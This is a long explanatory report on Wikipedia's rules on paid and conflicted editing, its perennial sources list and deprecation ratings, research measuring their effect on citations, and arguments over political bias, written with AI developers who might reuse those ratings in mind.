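In January 2026 Claire Wilmot reported for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had spent about a decade deceptively editing Wikipedia through a contractor for clients including the state of Qatar. Her investigation covered alleged edits from 2016 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. According to Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*, the edits buried references to critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup. Portland told the Guardian that it strictly follows the guidelines on all social media platforms.

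People told Wilmot about the arrangement, and she told Mantzarlis that she could check what they said against a great deal of evidence in Wikipedia's public records. An edit history shows who changed what and when, but not whether they were paid.

A November investigation shows how much such records can reveal without an informant. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine accounts made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races in the ten weeks before the US midterm elections. Most of the nine targeted candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win. Administrators blocked 13 accounts in all for sockpuppetry.

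One account, 4hgoat, rewrote the description of political positions on the Wikipedia page of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona. It removed a description of him as a moderate and added his appearance on a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later it added that his opponents had called him a socialist. The rewrites stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, and the page had about 10,800 views in that time.

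The shared devices, shared locations and quick restorations after blocks are good evidence that some of the accounts were working together, but not that anyone paid for the edits. Although the new text matched the Republican campaign's message, an unpaid supporter could have copied that message from an advertisement. The case proves sockpuppetry but shouldn't be counted as paid editing.

The case is also hard to judge from the edit's text alone. Shah's opponents had called him a socialist, and the sentence correctly attributed the label to them. The edit was biased because of what the account removed and what it added instead. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a similar trap, in which an affiliated account rewrites a drug company's antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement".

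### Does disclosure burden only the honest?

Public relations staff have long complained that the rules put people who follow them at a disadvantage. If an employee discloses who her client is, she has to wait for a volunteer to make the change, while one who hides the connection can edit the article in a minute and may never get caught.

DiStaso's surveys are the main evidence about the wait. In 2012, DiStaso surveyed 1,284 people in public relations, mostly in North America. Among those who had requested changes on talk pages, 24% said they had never received a reply. DiStaso's 2013 survey, *Perceptions of Wikipedia by Public Relations Professionals*, drew 1,543 responses. In that survey, 51% said replies took days, according to the Institute for PR's *There's improvement but problems with Wikipedia's bright line rule continue*.

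A few days is a tolerable wait for most corrections to an encyclopedia, but getting no reply is a failure. The figures are old, however, and rely on people's memories, even though talk pages record the date of every request and reply. They also come from a conflicted source, because the Public Relations Society of America published both studies and surveyed its members, who would gain from looser rules. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer.

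Ignorance of the rules was probably as big a problem as delay. In 2012 only 21% of respondents said they knew and understood Wikipedia's policy, and in 2013 only 25% were familiar with the bright line. In 2013, 60% agreed that editing a client's article was common practice in their profession, and about 13% of the North Americans agreed that posing as somebody else to do it was common. These answers describe what respondents believed about their colleagues, so they don't measure how many respondents had done either themselves.

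People with a conflict of interest can follow the rules and still be criticized. In 2013 critics accused BP of rewriting its own environmental record on Wikipedia, although the company had only made requests on talk pages. For readers, the critics' complaint was reasonable, because text that a volunteer copies from a company is still the company's text. But another company could easily conclude that being open had brought BP bad publicity that secrecy might have avoided.

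The rules also burden volunteers, who have to check requests from people who are paid for their time and can argue all day. The guideline warns volunteers that paid editors may be using long talk-page discussions to justify their fees, and it tells paid editors to be brief. QUT, an Australian university, reports two opposite complaints about the disclosure rule from within the community. Some critics say that paid editing can never be neutral, so disclosure doesn't make it acceptable, while others say that compulsory disclosure invades editors' privacy.

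And the disclosure rule doesn't cover unpaid advocates. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) describes a dispute between an anonymous activist and accounts that seemed to belong to people connected with a mining company. The company's side apparently broke the rules on conflicts of interest, shared accounts and paid editing. But the activist had started the dispute by adding controversial claims without references. A check on payment would have caught only the company's side, so only the ordinary rules on sources could deal with both.

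The best reply to the complaint is that requiring disclosure gives honest firms a rule to follow and makes secrecy riskier for the others. The UK's Chartered Institute of Public Relations told practitioners in its Wikipedia guidance, CIPR (2012), not to edit articles about their clients or employers. TNW (2015) reported that several prominent firms had signed an agreement to follow Wikipedia's rules on paid editing. A firm that has publicly accepted a rule has more to lose when a journalist finds it breaking that rule. But nobody has shown how many firms this deters, and the Portland allegations concern a period that began after the agreement.

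The complaint about delay is a strong reason to answer requests faster, but not a reason to drop disclosure. Without disclosure, the volunteer reading Clearbrook's request would no longer know to look for the missing 82%.

### The cases nobody can count

We can't currently test the complaint that disclosure misses most offenders, because Wikipedia can count only the offenders it catches. Mantzarlis reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 "sockmasters", people who run two or more accounts to deceive others. Many of them may have had no client, and the figure excludes paid editors who use a single account. If the number rises next year, it could be because of more cheating or more thorough investigations.

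In its 2015 statement on Orangemoody, the Wikimedia Foundation said that undisclosed paid advocacy "does not happen often", but it had no way of knowing how much had escaped notice. The research on detection has the same weakness. Joshi and colleagues trained and tested their program on paid editors whom volunteers had already found, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect those who had avoided suspicion. Some of the supposedly innocent accounts in the comparison group may have been paid editors whose work looked normal.

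Volunteers could get a better estimate by choosing company articles at random and investigating each one as thoroughly as they investigated Orangemoody. That would reveal some of the sockpuppets that ordinary reports miss, but probably not a freelancer who uses one account, writes well and never mentions the client.

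## How does the perennial sources list work, and does it change what is cited?

Wikipedia's editors used to argue repeatedly about whether the same publications were reliable. One would cite a tabloid, another would remove the citation, and both would go to the reliable sources noticeboard and repeat arguments others had made there a year earlier. In 2018 editors started the perennial sources list, a public summary of how these disputes had ended. It rates whole publications, or large parts of them, while Wikipedia's other sourcing rules apply to one claim at a time. That makes the list the easiest part of the system for a programmer to copy. Researchers have tried to measure how it affects Wikipedia's citations.

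### How the Daily Mail became the first deprecated source

When editors deprecate a source, they formally agree that almost nobody should cite it for facts. The first source they deprecated was the Daily Mail, a British tabloid.

Wikipedia editors had argued about the Daily Mail since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement in Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication. In January 2017 an editor opened a request for comment on whether to keep citing the paper. The discussion closed on 8 February with a general ban on using it as a reference, especially where more reliable sources exist. The closing summary referred to the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication".

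The summary, reproduced in BetaNews's *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*, also addressed the minority's objections. Some participants thought the paper had been more reliable in the past, or wanted to cite it in articles about the paper itself. According to the summary, both points were valid but likely to come up very rarely. Others complained that singling out one newspaper left many equally poor sources untouched. That was beyond the scope of the discussion, but editors were free to open discussions about other sources, and they did. By May 2024 Wikipedia's deprecated sources page had just over 50 entries, and editors proposing new ones usually reused the 2017 wording.

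Some of the press called the decision a "ban", and The Signpost reported that some editors objected to the word. Editors can still cite the Daily Mail for its own opinions, for instance, and they aren't supposed to remove old citations without checking each one. But editors weren't sure what they had decided. In November 2019 one complained on the reliable sources noticeboard, in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, that people kept using the term "deprecated" but nobody agreed on its meaning. Another found the word in the second request for comment about the Daily Mail, but apparently not in the first.

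In that second discussion, which ended in 2019, editors considered a challenge to the original decision and upheld the decision. The Daily Mail entry now covers the paper's website, MailOnline, and still includes the remark that the paper may once have been more reliable. It doesn't cover the Mail on Sunday, a sister paper, which editors deprecated separately in November 2020.

According to the deprecated sources page, deprecation by itself only records how editors already treated a source, and its main purpose is to save time. The page warns against thinking of these sources as uniquely bad, since some were deprecated because editors who didn't know better kept citing them. Editors don't need to deprecate a satirical site such as The Onion unless someone seriously argues that it is reliable.

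### The five ratings

Wikipedia's list of perennial sources uses these ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | What an editor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors agree that it is reliable in most cases, within its areas of expertise | Cite it, after considering how much weight it deserves | Agence France-Presse, a news agency |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the circumstances | Decide case by case | AskMen, a lifestyle site |
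| Generally unreliable | Editors agree that it is questionable in most cases | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about living people | AlterNet, a partisan US news site |
| Deprecated | Editors agreed in a request for comment to deprecate it | Almost never cite it for facts, though uncontroversial descriptions of itself are allowed | Daily Mail |
| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused it, usually by spamming links | Nothing, unless the particular link is on a list of exceptions | The Points Guy, a travel and credit card site |

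Editors deprecate sources mainly for inaccuracy and blacklist them mainly for spam, so blacklisting isn't simply a harsher form of deprecation, and a source can have either status or both.

Software enforces the bottom two ratings, deprecated and blacklisted. If somebody with an established account tries to cite a deprecated source, a program called an edit filter typically displays a warning. The editor can cancel the edit or save it anyway, in which case the filter tags it for others to see. If the person has no account, or one less than seven days old, a bot will typically undo the edit. Nobody can save a new link to a blacklisted site without an exception. Editors decide on each of these measures separately. For example, they deprecated the National Enquirer but never agreed on a warning for it.

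A publication can get onto the list through either a completed request for comment on the noticeboard or two "significant" discussions. A discussion counts as significant if at least two people comment on the source's reliability when its name is in the heading, or at least three when it isn't. Only a newer request for comment can overturn the result of an older one, unless the older one is clearly out of date. Editors mark most entries as stale after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, but they should generally assume that the rating still holds.

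The procedure can go wrong. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and put the television channel 112 Ukraine on the spam blacklist with them. In 2020 somebody pointed out that the original discussion had never specifically mentioned the channel. Editors removed it from the blacklist, discussed it properly and rated it generally unreliable. It was possible to find the mistake because each entry links to the public discussions behind it.

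### One publication, several ratings

A single rating can be too crude for a large publication, so editors often split the entry. They do so in at least three ways:

- By topic. They reached no consensus on the Turkish state news agency Anadolu in general, but rated it generally unreliable for controversial subjects and international politics.
- By period. They deprecated the Russian news site Lenta.ru only from 12 March 2014 onwards. CNET, a technology site, has three ratings: generally reliable until October 2020, when a marketing company bought it, no consensus for the next two years, and generally unreliable since November 2022, when it began publishing articles written by AI.
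- By section. Articles by Forbes.com's outside contributors have an entry of their own.

Some sources' ratings vary by topic because of the publisher's interests. Arab News is usable on most topics, but editors consider it biased and not independent on Saudi politics because of its close ties to the Saudi government. They treat Asian News International, an Indian agency, as less reliable wherever the Indian government may have a stake. The list also notes commercial interests. The entry for Army Recognition, a defense news site, says it reproduces press releases without doing its own reporting, and records editors' allegations that companies pay it for coverage. Editors blacklisted The Points Guy partly because of its relationship with the credit card companies it covers.

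These entries come close to treating a conflict of interest as a relation between a source and a subject. But they are scattered through the summaries, and the list has no column for ownership or funding. The list would help little with Clearbrook's eight documents, because only the magazine is likely to have a rating, and that rating wouldn't cover its sponsored article.

The list's introduction warns readers about sponsored content and against applying the ratings mechanically. A rating doesn't automatically approve or ban everything a publication prints. An editor reminded colleagues of this in May 2023 in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 405*, another part of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, during an argument over the New York Post's reports on the Long Island Rail Road. Another participant had pointed out that the state's transport authority saw merit in the reports. A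 discussion can find a particular report reliable even if the newspaper has a poor rating.

The exceptions apply even to deprecated sources. Occupy Democrats, a left-wing US site, is listed as deprecated in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/6*, part of Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Editors can't cite it for facts, but they can cite it for opinions if they name it in the sentence. A program that copied only the word "deprecated" would miss the exception for opinions.

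A publication's absence from the list also means very little. The publication may cover a niche subject, or be so good or so bad that nobody needed to discuss it. An AI system that treated unlisted publications as doubtful would penalise most specialist journals, while treating them as reliable would lead it to accept Clearbrook's trade sites.

### What editors dislike about the list

In September 2024 an editor opened a long discussion of the list's faults on its Wikipedia talk page, preserved in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*. The editor considered the list unmanageably long and full of entries that didn't belong. Some entries covered sources that nobody seriously disputes, such as the BBC. Others relied on discussions that were more than ten years old, had fewer than five participants, or had taken place only so that somebody could add the source to the list. The list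 had started as an index of recurring arguments but, in this editor's view, had become a list of approved and unapproved sources.

The editor proposed requiring at least three discussions within the past five or ten years, each with at least five people commenting on the source. Someone pointed out that an age limit would delete the entries that work best, because nobody discusses a source again once its entry has settled the argument. Others wanted the list to be longer but better organised. One opponent of drastic cuts said that Wikipedia's sourcing had improved dramatically since the list began, and that the entries were only ever meant as rough gauges of opinion. The proposer dropped the stricter criteria after two days.

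Part of this disagreement is about whether the list is an index of old arguments or a directory of good and bad sources. An index needs to describe the arguments accurately, while a directory needs to be right about the sources themselves and up to date. Wikipedia's editors never quite chose between the two. An outside developer would want a directory of sources but would actually get an index of arguments.

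The list is also misused, according to an editor who wrote in October 2024 that people treat it as an excuse to remove deprecated sources from any article they appear in, which the rules discourage. The ratings can also be hard to change. According to Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide, a reference for volunteers who check new articles, an editor who challenges a source on the list is much less likely to change the consensus than one who challenges a source that has been discussed only once. The guide has its own three-level ratings, which were one editor's reading of past discussions. According to a participant in the September debate, other editors had copied these ratings uncritically into their scripts, which the guide's creator never intended.

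Some ratings have little support, such as the one for Bild, a German tabloid. In December 2024 an editor asked why Bild was listed as generally unreliable based on three small discussions and no request for comment. Others pointed out that the German Press Council had reprimanded Bild's publications 26 times in 2021 alone. The first editor replied, fairly, that violations of people's privacy don't show whether a newspaper gets its facts right. The discussion ended with someone opening a request for comment.

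An entry can even contradict itself. In 2025, one part of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/7*, gave the status "no consensus" to Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticises dubious treatments. The summary beside that status still began by describing the site as generally reliable. A person would follow the links to find out why the two differed, but a program would use whichever field its programmer had chosen.

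By then the list had grown too large for Wikipedia's software. One of its most active contributors reported that the page kept freezing during edits, and editors split it into subpages in December 2024.

### Measuring the quality of references

The main historical evidence on the list comes from Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. They followed citations on the English Wikipedia from 2010 to 2020, using about 27 million versions of 20,000 random pages and the 10,000 most viewed. They calculated two scores for each version.

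*Reference need* is the share of sentences that ought to have a citation but don't:

RN = 1 − (1/|P|) × Σ cᵢ

P is the set of sentences that a trained program classifies as needing a citation, such as a sentence about how many homes a hurricane destroyed. |P| is the number of sentences in P. For each sentence i in P, cᵢ is 1 if it has a citation and 0 if it doesn't. If an article has 40 such sentences and 30 of them have citations, its reference need is 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

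*Reference risk* is the share of an article's citations that point to deprecated or blacklisted sources:

RR = x/N

An article's reference risk is x/N, where N is the number of citations in the article and x is the number of sentences that cite a risky source. If an article has 50 citations and one sentence cites a deprecated source, its reference risk is 1/50, or 2%.

Neither score measures conflicts of interest. An article on water filters could cite Clearbrook's product page, its press release and all three trade sites and still have a reference risk of zero, because none of them is deprecated or blacklisted. Those citations would also lower the article's reference need.

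Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, until more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. It began to fall on the random pages in 2018, the year the list appeared, and on the most viewed pages in 2016. Risky citations were most common in articles on culture, including the media and biographies, and rarer in the sciences. The result for biographies is worrying because Wikipedia's rules are strictest about living people.

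The odds that a page's reference risk had fallen were 9.61 times as high for the most viewed pages as for random ones, though this figure probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers counted a page as improved only if its score went down, so a page that had never cited a risky source couldn't improve, and little-read pages with few citations are more likely never to have cited one.

The researchers also counted how many articles cited at least one site from a given list, before the perennial sources list existed and in March 2022:

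| List | Sites | Articles citing it before 2018 | Articles citing it in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perennial sources list, all ratings | 356 | 17.4% | 20.1% |
| Perennial sources list, deprecated and blacklisted only | 54 | 0.95% | 0.17% |
| Outside list of false and misleading news sites | 791 | 0.65% | 0.65% |

The remaining 0.17% was still about 11,000 articles. The outside list, which the media scholar Melissa Zimdars compiled in 2016, roughly shows what happened to suspect sites in general. If editors had simply become stricter about all suspect sites, the figure for her list should have fallen too.

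Finally, the team measured how long a risky citation survived before somebody removed it, comparing the year before a source received its bad rating with the year after. The median fell from 146 days to 45, according to the labels on the paper's graph. Survival time at the 75th percentile, the point by which three-quarters of the citations had been removed, fell by only about two months, probably because the longer-lasting citations sit in articles that few people check.

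### Did the list cause the improvement?

Baigutanova and colleagues conclude that the ratings encouraged editors to remove bad sources faster. This is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Editors choose to deprecate sources that already worry them, and by Wikipedia's own account deprecation mostly confirms what editors were doing anyway. The citations might have started disappearing faster even if nobody had recorded the decision. The fall in risk on the most viewed pages also began before the Daily Mail decision and two years before the list existed.

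The best answer to this objection is that the figure for Zimdars's list stayed flat, which makes a general clean-up less likely. Editors may still have cleaned up the particular sources they had been arguing about. The news site Daily Dot also published an update to Zimdars's list, and the share of articles citing the 175 sites on it went from below 0.1% to below 0.001%. That could be a steep fall without any rating, but the numbers are too small and too vaguely reported to tell.

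The threefold drop also excludes two of the best-known deprecated sources, the British tabloids the Daily Mail and The Sun. The researchers left them out of their main analysis because editors had discussed their status several times and, in the researchers' view, hadn't reached a definite consensus. That is an odd description of the Daily Mail, whose deprecation editors had upheld in 2019. When the researchers included the two papers in a separate graph, citations to them were mostly long-lived, so the list may have had less effect on them.

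The measure also leaves out citations that nobody ever removed, because a citation's lifespan ends only when somebody removes it. The medians therefore measure how quickly editors removed the citations they did remove, but not how many they missed.

Within a short time, a source gets a public debate, a rating, usually an automatic warning and sometimes a block on new links. The researchers excluded edits by bots, but people also behave differently after reading a warning. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the list from the effects of the debate before it or the software after it. This is the most important gap for an AI developer, who could easily copy the ratings but would struggle to reproduce a community of editors who have just argued about a source.

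A better test would compare deprecated sources with similar ones that editors discussed at about the same time but decided not to deprecate. If citations of both groups disappeared at the same rate, the cause would be the debates, but if only citations of the deprecated sources disappeared, it would be the ratings and warnings.

Even if the list caused the fall, 54 sites are a tiny part of the web, and the researchers describe their measure of risk as a lower bound. They also didn't check whether a cited page supports the sentence citing it. An editor might replace a deprecated tabloid with a respectable newspaper that never mentions the claim, and the article's reference risk would still go down. The list probably makes editors remove certain sources sooner, but it is much less certain that this has made the articles more accurate.

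### Are experienced editors better at avoiding risky sources?

To see who improves an article's references, Baigutanova and colleagues also compared the quarter of editors with the most past edits to the quarter with the fewest. They considered only edits that changed a score, and matched edits of similar size on articles with similar topics and scores. They concluded that experienced editors add more of the missing citations and are better at removing and avoiding risky sources.

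The results support this for missing citations but are mixed for risky sources. On the most viewed pages, experienced editors lowered reference risk by about 0.1 percentage points per edit, while novices hardly changed it. But on the random pages, the table shows novices lowering it by 0.3 points and experienced editors by only 0.1, the opposite of the summary. This probably isn't a sign error, because the test statistic printed beside the two numbers agrees with them.

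When the researchers repeated the comparison with another method of matching edits, novices on random pages raised the risk by 0.1 points, and experienced editors again did better. Because the result changes direction with the matching method, it is weak evidence.

They also suggest that novices learn from experienced editors, whom they might meet by working on the same article on the same day. On random pages, novices who had worked alongside an experienced editor in this way added less risk in later edits than novices who hadn't. On the most viewed pages, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, and it was no longer statistically significant with the second matching method. Novices who work on busy articles alongside experienced editors may also have been more careful to begin with. The study offers little evidence that an AI system should trust a citation more because an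 experienced editor added it.

### Can editing behaviour predict a source's rating?

The list covers only sources that people have argued about, but editors give some sign of what they think of any source when they add or remove a citation to it. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) tried to predict sources' ratings from these edits. Their program uses 52 measures of how widely editors cite a website, how long the citations last, and how many people add or remove them. It doesn't use the text of the sources or the articles.

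The researchers took the ratings from the March 2023 perennial sources list. They counted generally reliable sites as reliable, counted sites with any of the bottom three ratings as unreliable, and ignored sites without a consensus. They tested the program on articles about climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and the media. In each test, they hid one site's rating and had the program predict it from the rest.

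For English articles on climate change, the program caught 83% of the unreliable sites, and 83% of the sites it flagged as unreliable had a bad rating. Its F1 score, averaged over reliable and unreliable sites, was 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program catches most cases and raises few false alarms. On the other English topics, F1 ranged from 0.75 for history to 0.88 for COVID-19. The program did much worse in smaller languages, which have fewer edits to learn from. On climate change, it beat random guessing in only 44% of the smallest language editions tested.

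One of the most useful signals of a site's rating was how long its citations stay in articles, with longer survival suggesting a good rating. If registered editors, rather than anonymous ones, finally remove the citations, the site probably has a bad rating.

The reasoning here is partly circular, which weakens the case for using this method to rate the whole web without any debate. Once editors have deprecated a source, they remove it because of its rating, and the program then "predicts" the rating from the removals. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested for something like this by using only edits from before July 2018, when the list was new. With the same amount of data, the program did notably worse.

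The result supports both the view that the list changed how editors treat sources and the view that it recorded what they already did. Editors' behaviour matched the ratings more closely after the list appeared, as it would if they were following it. Changes in the sources may also explain some of this, since the ratings date from 2023. But even the older edits contained a useful signal, so editors were already treating many of these sources differently before they were listed.

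The program judged ResearchGate, a site where researchers upload their papers, to be reliable, although the list rates it as unreliable because anybody can post there without peer review. Editors often link to it because it offers free copies of papers from proper journals, so the mistake comes partly from rating the website instead of the paper. The program also scored Science-Based Medicine like an unreliable source in biology articles while its official rating was still good. Editors later changed that rating to "no consensus", so the program may have detected doubts that the list hadn't yet recorded, though one case could easily be a coincidence.

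The program learned Wikipedia editors' judgments, and these don't transfer well. The researchers also tried to predict the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that grades news outlets and that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. Only 32% of the sites the program classified as unreliable had a bad grade there.

Editing behaviour is an especially poor guide to whether a conflicted source is reliable. Clearbrook's product page could stay in an article for years as the source for the cartridge's size, because nobody has a reason to remove it. The program would give the page a higher score for lasting that long, and a system that relied on the score might then accept the page's claim about lead.

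## Are Wikipedia's source judgments fair enough to copy?

A program that learns from Wikipedia's source ratings also learns any flaws in them. The best-known complaint is that editors treat conservative publications more harshly than liberal ones. If that is true, an AI system that used the ratings would pass the bias on to people who had never heard of them and had no talk page where they could object.

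### The critics' case

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left more than 20 years ago, has long criticised it. In *Abolish source blacklists*, the third of his Nine Theses for reforming the site, he calls its perennial sources list "deeply partisan". Editors have deprecated Breitbart, the Daily Caller and the Epoch Times. They rate The Federalist, the New York Post and much of Fox News's reporting as generally unreliable, but CNN, MSNBC, The Nation and Mother Jones as generally reliable. Sanger adds that some Christian, Jewish and Hindu sources also have bad ratings.

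He argues that the list works as a blacklist, even though its own page says it isn't policy, and that facts reported only by disfavoured outlets rarely get into articles. His examples include the Hunter Biden laptop story and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which he says mainstream outlets accepted only later. He also suspects that editors reached many decisions without much input from the wider community, because most conservatives who worked on political topics have left in disgust. He gives no figures for either claim.

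Sanger would move the list to its creator's personal page and let editors cite a much broader range of sources, attributing controversial views to whoever holds them. He also proposes competing articles on the same topic, each neutral within a declared framework. Editors could then keep the list for one framework, which he calls GASP, for "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive".

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the US Senate's commerce committee, attacked the list in an October 2025 letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, published in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. He contrasted the top rating editors give the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-wing group, with their treatment of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank they have both deprecated and blacklisted. He was also worried about AI, because developers train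 every major language model on Wikipedia.

### The defence

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence (NPOV means "neutral point of view"). Four of its five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they are a conflicted source on this question, but much of what they say is easy to check against Wikipedia's rules.

Their main point is that editors distinguish bias from unreliability. A government's website may give only the official view and still be an excellent source for that view. Left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and AlterNet have bad ratings too, and Johnson and colleagues note that editors consider HuffPost reliable only outside politics.

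A few examples from each side can't settle the argument, though. The distinction also protects conservatives less than it seems to. Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to represent views in proportion to their prominence in *reliable* sources. If editors wrongly rate a newspaper as unreliable, they lose its reporting and also stop counting it when deciding how much space its side's views deserve.

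Defenders also say that bad ratings follow from records of error. That is true of some entries, such as the Daily Mail, where the decision cited fabrication. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to count errors, and some of the evidence about Bild concerned privacy rather than accuracy, so the claim is unproven for the list as a whole.

The critics have a stronger case about participation, since the list's rules say two discussions with two commenters each can be enough for an entry. They are also partly right about the blacklist. Deprecation officially allows exceptions, but warnings and bots discourage people from using them, and some Wikipedia editors complain that others delete deprecated sources on sight.

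Anyone can read the discussions and ask for a new one, which is an advantage over a secret list. Editors have corrected mistakes this way, as with 112 Ukraine. But being able to reopen a decision helps less if the same few people take part each time.

### What would show that the ratings are unfair?

Suppose editors rate 100 conservative outlets and 100 liberal ones, and give bad ratings to 30 of the conservative outlets and 10 of the liberal ones. If those 40 outlets are the only ones that regularly publish false reports, the ratings are accurate. If 20 outlets on each side do, editors have rated at least ten conservative outlets too harshly and at least ten liberal ones too leniently. The number of bad ratings on each side is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the editors were fair. Equal numbers wouldn't prove fairness either, because one side may publish more false reports.

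A proper test would compare the ratings of conservative and liberal outlets with similar rates of serious error. None of Sanger, Cruz, or Johnson and colleagues makes this comparison. Sanger's examples of stories that disfavoured outlets got right can't replace it, because even an outlet that prints every rumour will sometimes be first with a true story, and he doesn't count the stories these outlets got wrong.

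His remedy of attribution has a similar weakness. Naming the newspaper lets readers allow for its politics when they judge an opinion, but it works badly for an invented quotation, which they can't check.

### The political lean of cited news

Researchers have measured which news sources editors cite, which is easier than measuring whether the ratings are fair. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, started from 29.3 million citations in the English Wikipedia of May 2020. They matched 4.9 million of them to an index of the politics of each outlet's Facebook followers. An outlet's score is

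P = −2a − b + d + 2e

where a, b, d and e are the shares of its followers who are very liberal, liberal, conservative and very conservative. Moderates count as zero. If an outlet's followers are 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 35% moderate, 10% conservative and 5% very conservative, it scores −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.5.

The average citation scored −0.51, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the liberal end of the scale. Most citations fell between −1 and 0. Citations leaned liberal in every broad subject area, although sport had more conservative-leaning citations than most topics.

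Johnson and colleagues object that the matched citations are a small and unrepresentative part of the total. The matched citations make up 16.6% of all citations, but most of the rest don't go to news. Yang and Colavizza put the number of news citations at 8.9 million, so the matched citations may cover around half of them.

A more serious problem is that the study doesn't give a baseline, meaning the average score of all the English-language news that editors could have cited. If that average is also about −0.5, editors may be choosing sources without regard to politics. The score also describes an outlet's audience rather than its articles.

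Yang and Colavizza tested one innocent explanation, that editors choose accurate outlets and these happen to have liberal audiences. They took accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and ran a regression that also controlled for the articles' topics. Compared with outlets rated "mostly factual", those rated "high" had slightly more liberal audiences, by 0.09 points. But outlets rated "very high" had audiences 0.16 points more conservative than the "mostly factual" group, and those rated "mixed" had audiences 0.20 points more liberal. The model explained less than 5% of the variation in political lean.

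This is weak evidence against the innocent explanation because the data include only sources that editors cited. If editors had already rejected many inaccurate conservative outlets, those outlets would hardly appear in the sample, and the regression could miss a real link.

A similar lean appears in Community Notes, the fact-checks that users write on X. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), one of the few studies to classify the notes' sources, reports that about 52% of notes had a clear left-leaning bias in their sources and 14% a right-leaning one. X's users don't work from a perennial sources list, so a lopsided mix can arise without one. The comparison is imperfect because the notes often link to Wikipedia and the political labels again come from Media Bias/Fact Check.

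### Does the lean reach the articles?

Cruz's letter also quotes a study of Wikipedia's wording, which David Rozado carried out for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado found that articles attach negative sentiment to right-leaning terms more often than to left-leaning ones. He also found that articles link right-leaning terms more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning terms more often with joy. The passages Cruz quotes give the direction of these differences but not their size.

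Sentiment alone is a poor measure of fairness, because a fair biography of a politician convicted of fraud will contain many negative words. Johnson and colleagues point out that software often can't distinguish a neutral sentence about someone's death from a hostile sentence about something harmless. They suggest comparing an article's language with that of the sources it cites, which would show whether editors had added hostility.

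Classifiers that guess an author's politics have a related problem. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an AI-written rival. For sentences about Ohio's governor signing an abortion law, a classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia. But Wikipedia's sentence just reports the signing and what the law prohibits. Its low score means only that it doesn't sound conservative, which is also true of a neutral sentence.

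Older research suggests that editing can reduce bias. Greenstein and Zhu, whose work Yang and Colavizza summarise, counted phrases typical of each US party and found that Wikipedia's early liberal slant declined over time. Their method also has gaps, since 60% of the articles on US politics contained none of the phrases. Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, defends the rules in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), but says that less popular articles don't consistently get enough attention and that she routinely repairs ones that flatter their subjects.

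### Who is left to decide?

If editing corrects bias, the outcome depends on who is still editing. Steinsson (2024), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, argues that the English Wikipedia changed greatly because some editors left and others stayed. Its early rules were ambiguous, so editors fought over what neutrality required in articles on fringe beliefs. Each dispute strengthened the winners' reading of the rules. Editors who supported fringe content got discouraged and left or were forced out, which made the next dispute easier for the winners. Steinsson compared articles over time and found they had become more reliable as a result.

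Sanger describes much the same process and considers it a disaster. He and Steinsson could both be right about different topics. Losing editors who believe in miracle cures probably improves medical articles, but losing conservatives could make articles on taxation worse. Steinsson's evidence is about fringe content, so it doesn't show that editors rate ordinary conservative newspapers fairly.

Johnson and colleagues cite work by Shi and others, who surveyed editors about their politics and found that more politically mixed groups argued more constructively and produced better articles. Only 118 of the 500 editors they contacted replied, so the finding calls for some caution.

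On 19 June 2026, Sanger tried to change the mix himself by proposing WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of editors who would push for a wider range of views and sources. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, he shared a link to the debate with his 91,000 followers on X. When one of them asked about joining, he replied that "the playground moms who rule Wikipedia" might block him for answering. Editors accused him of canvassing, which means notifying people to push a discussion towards a particular result, and banned him indefinitely within days.

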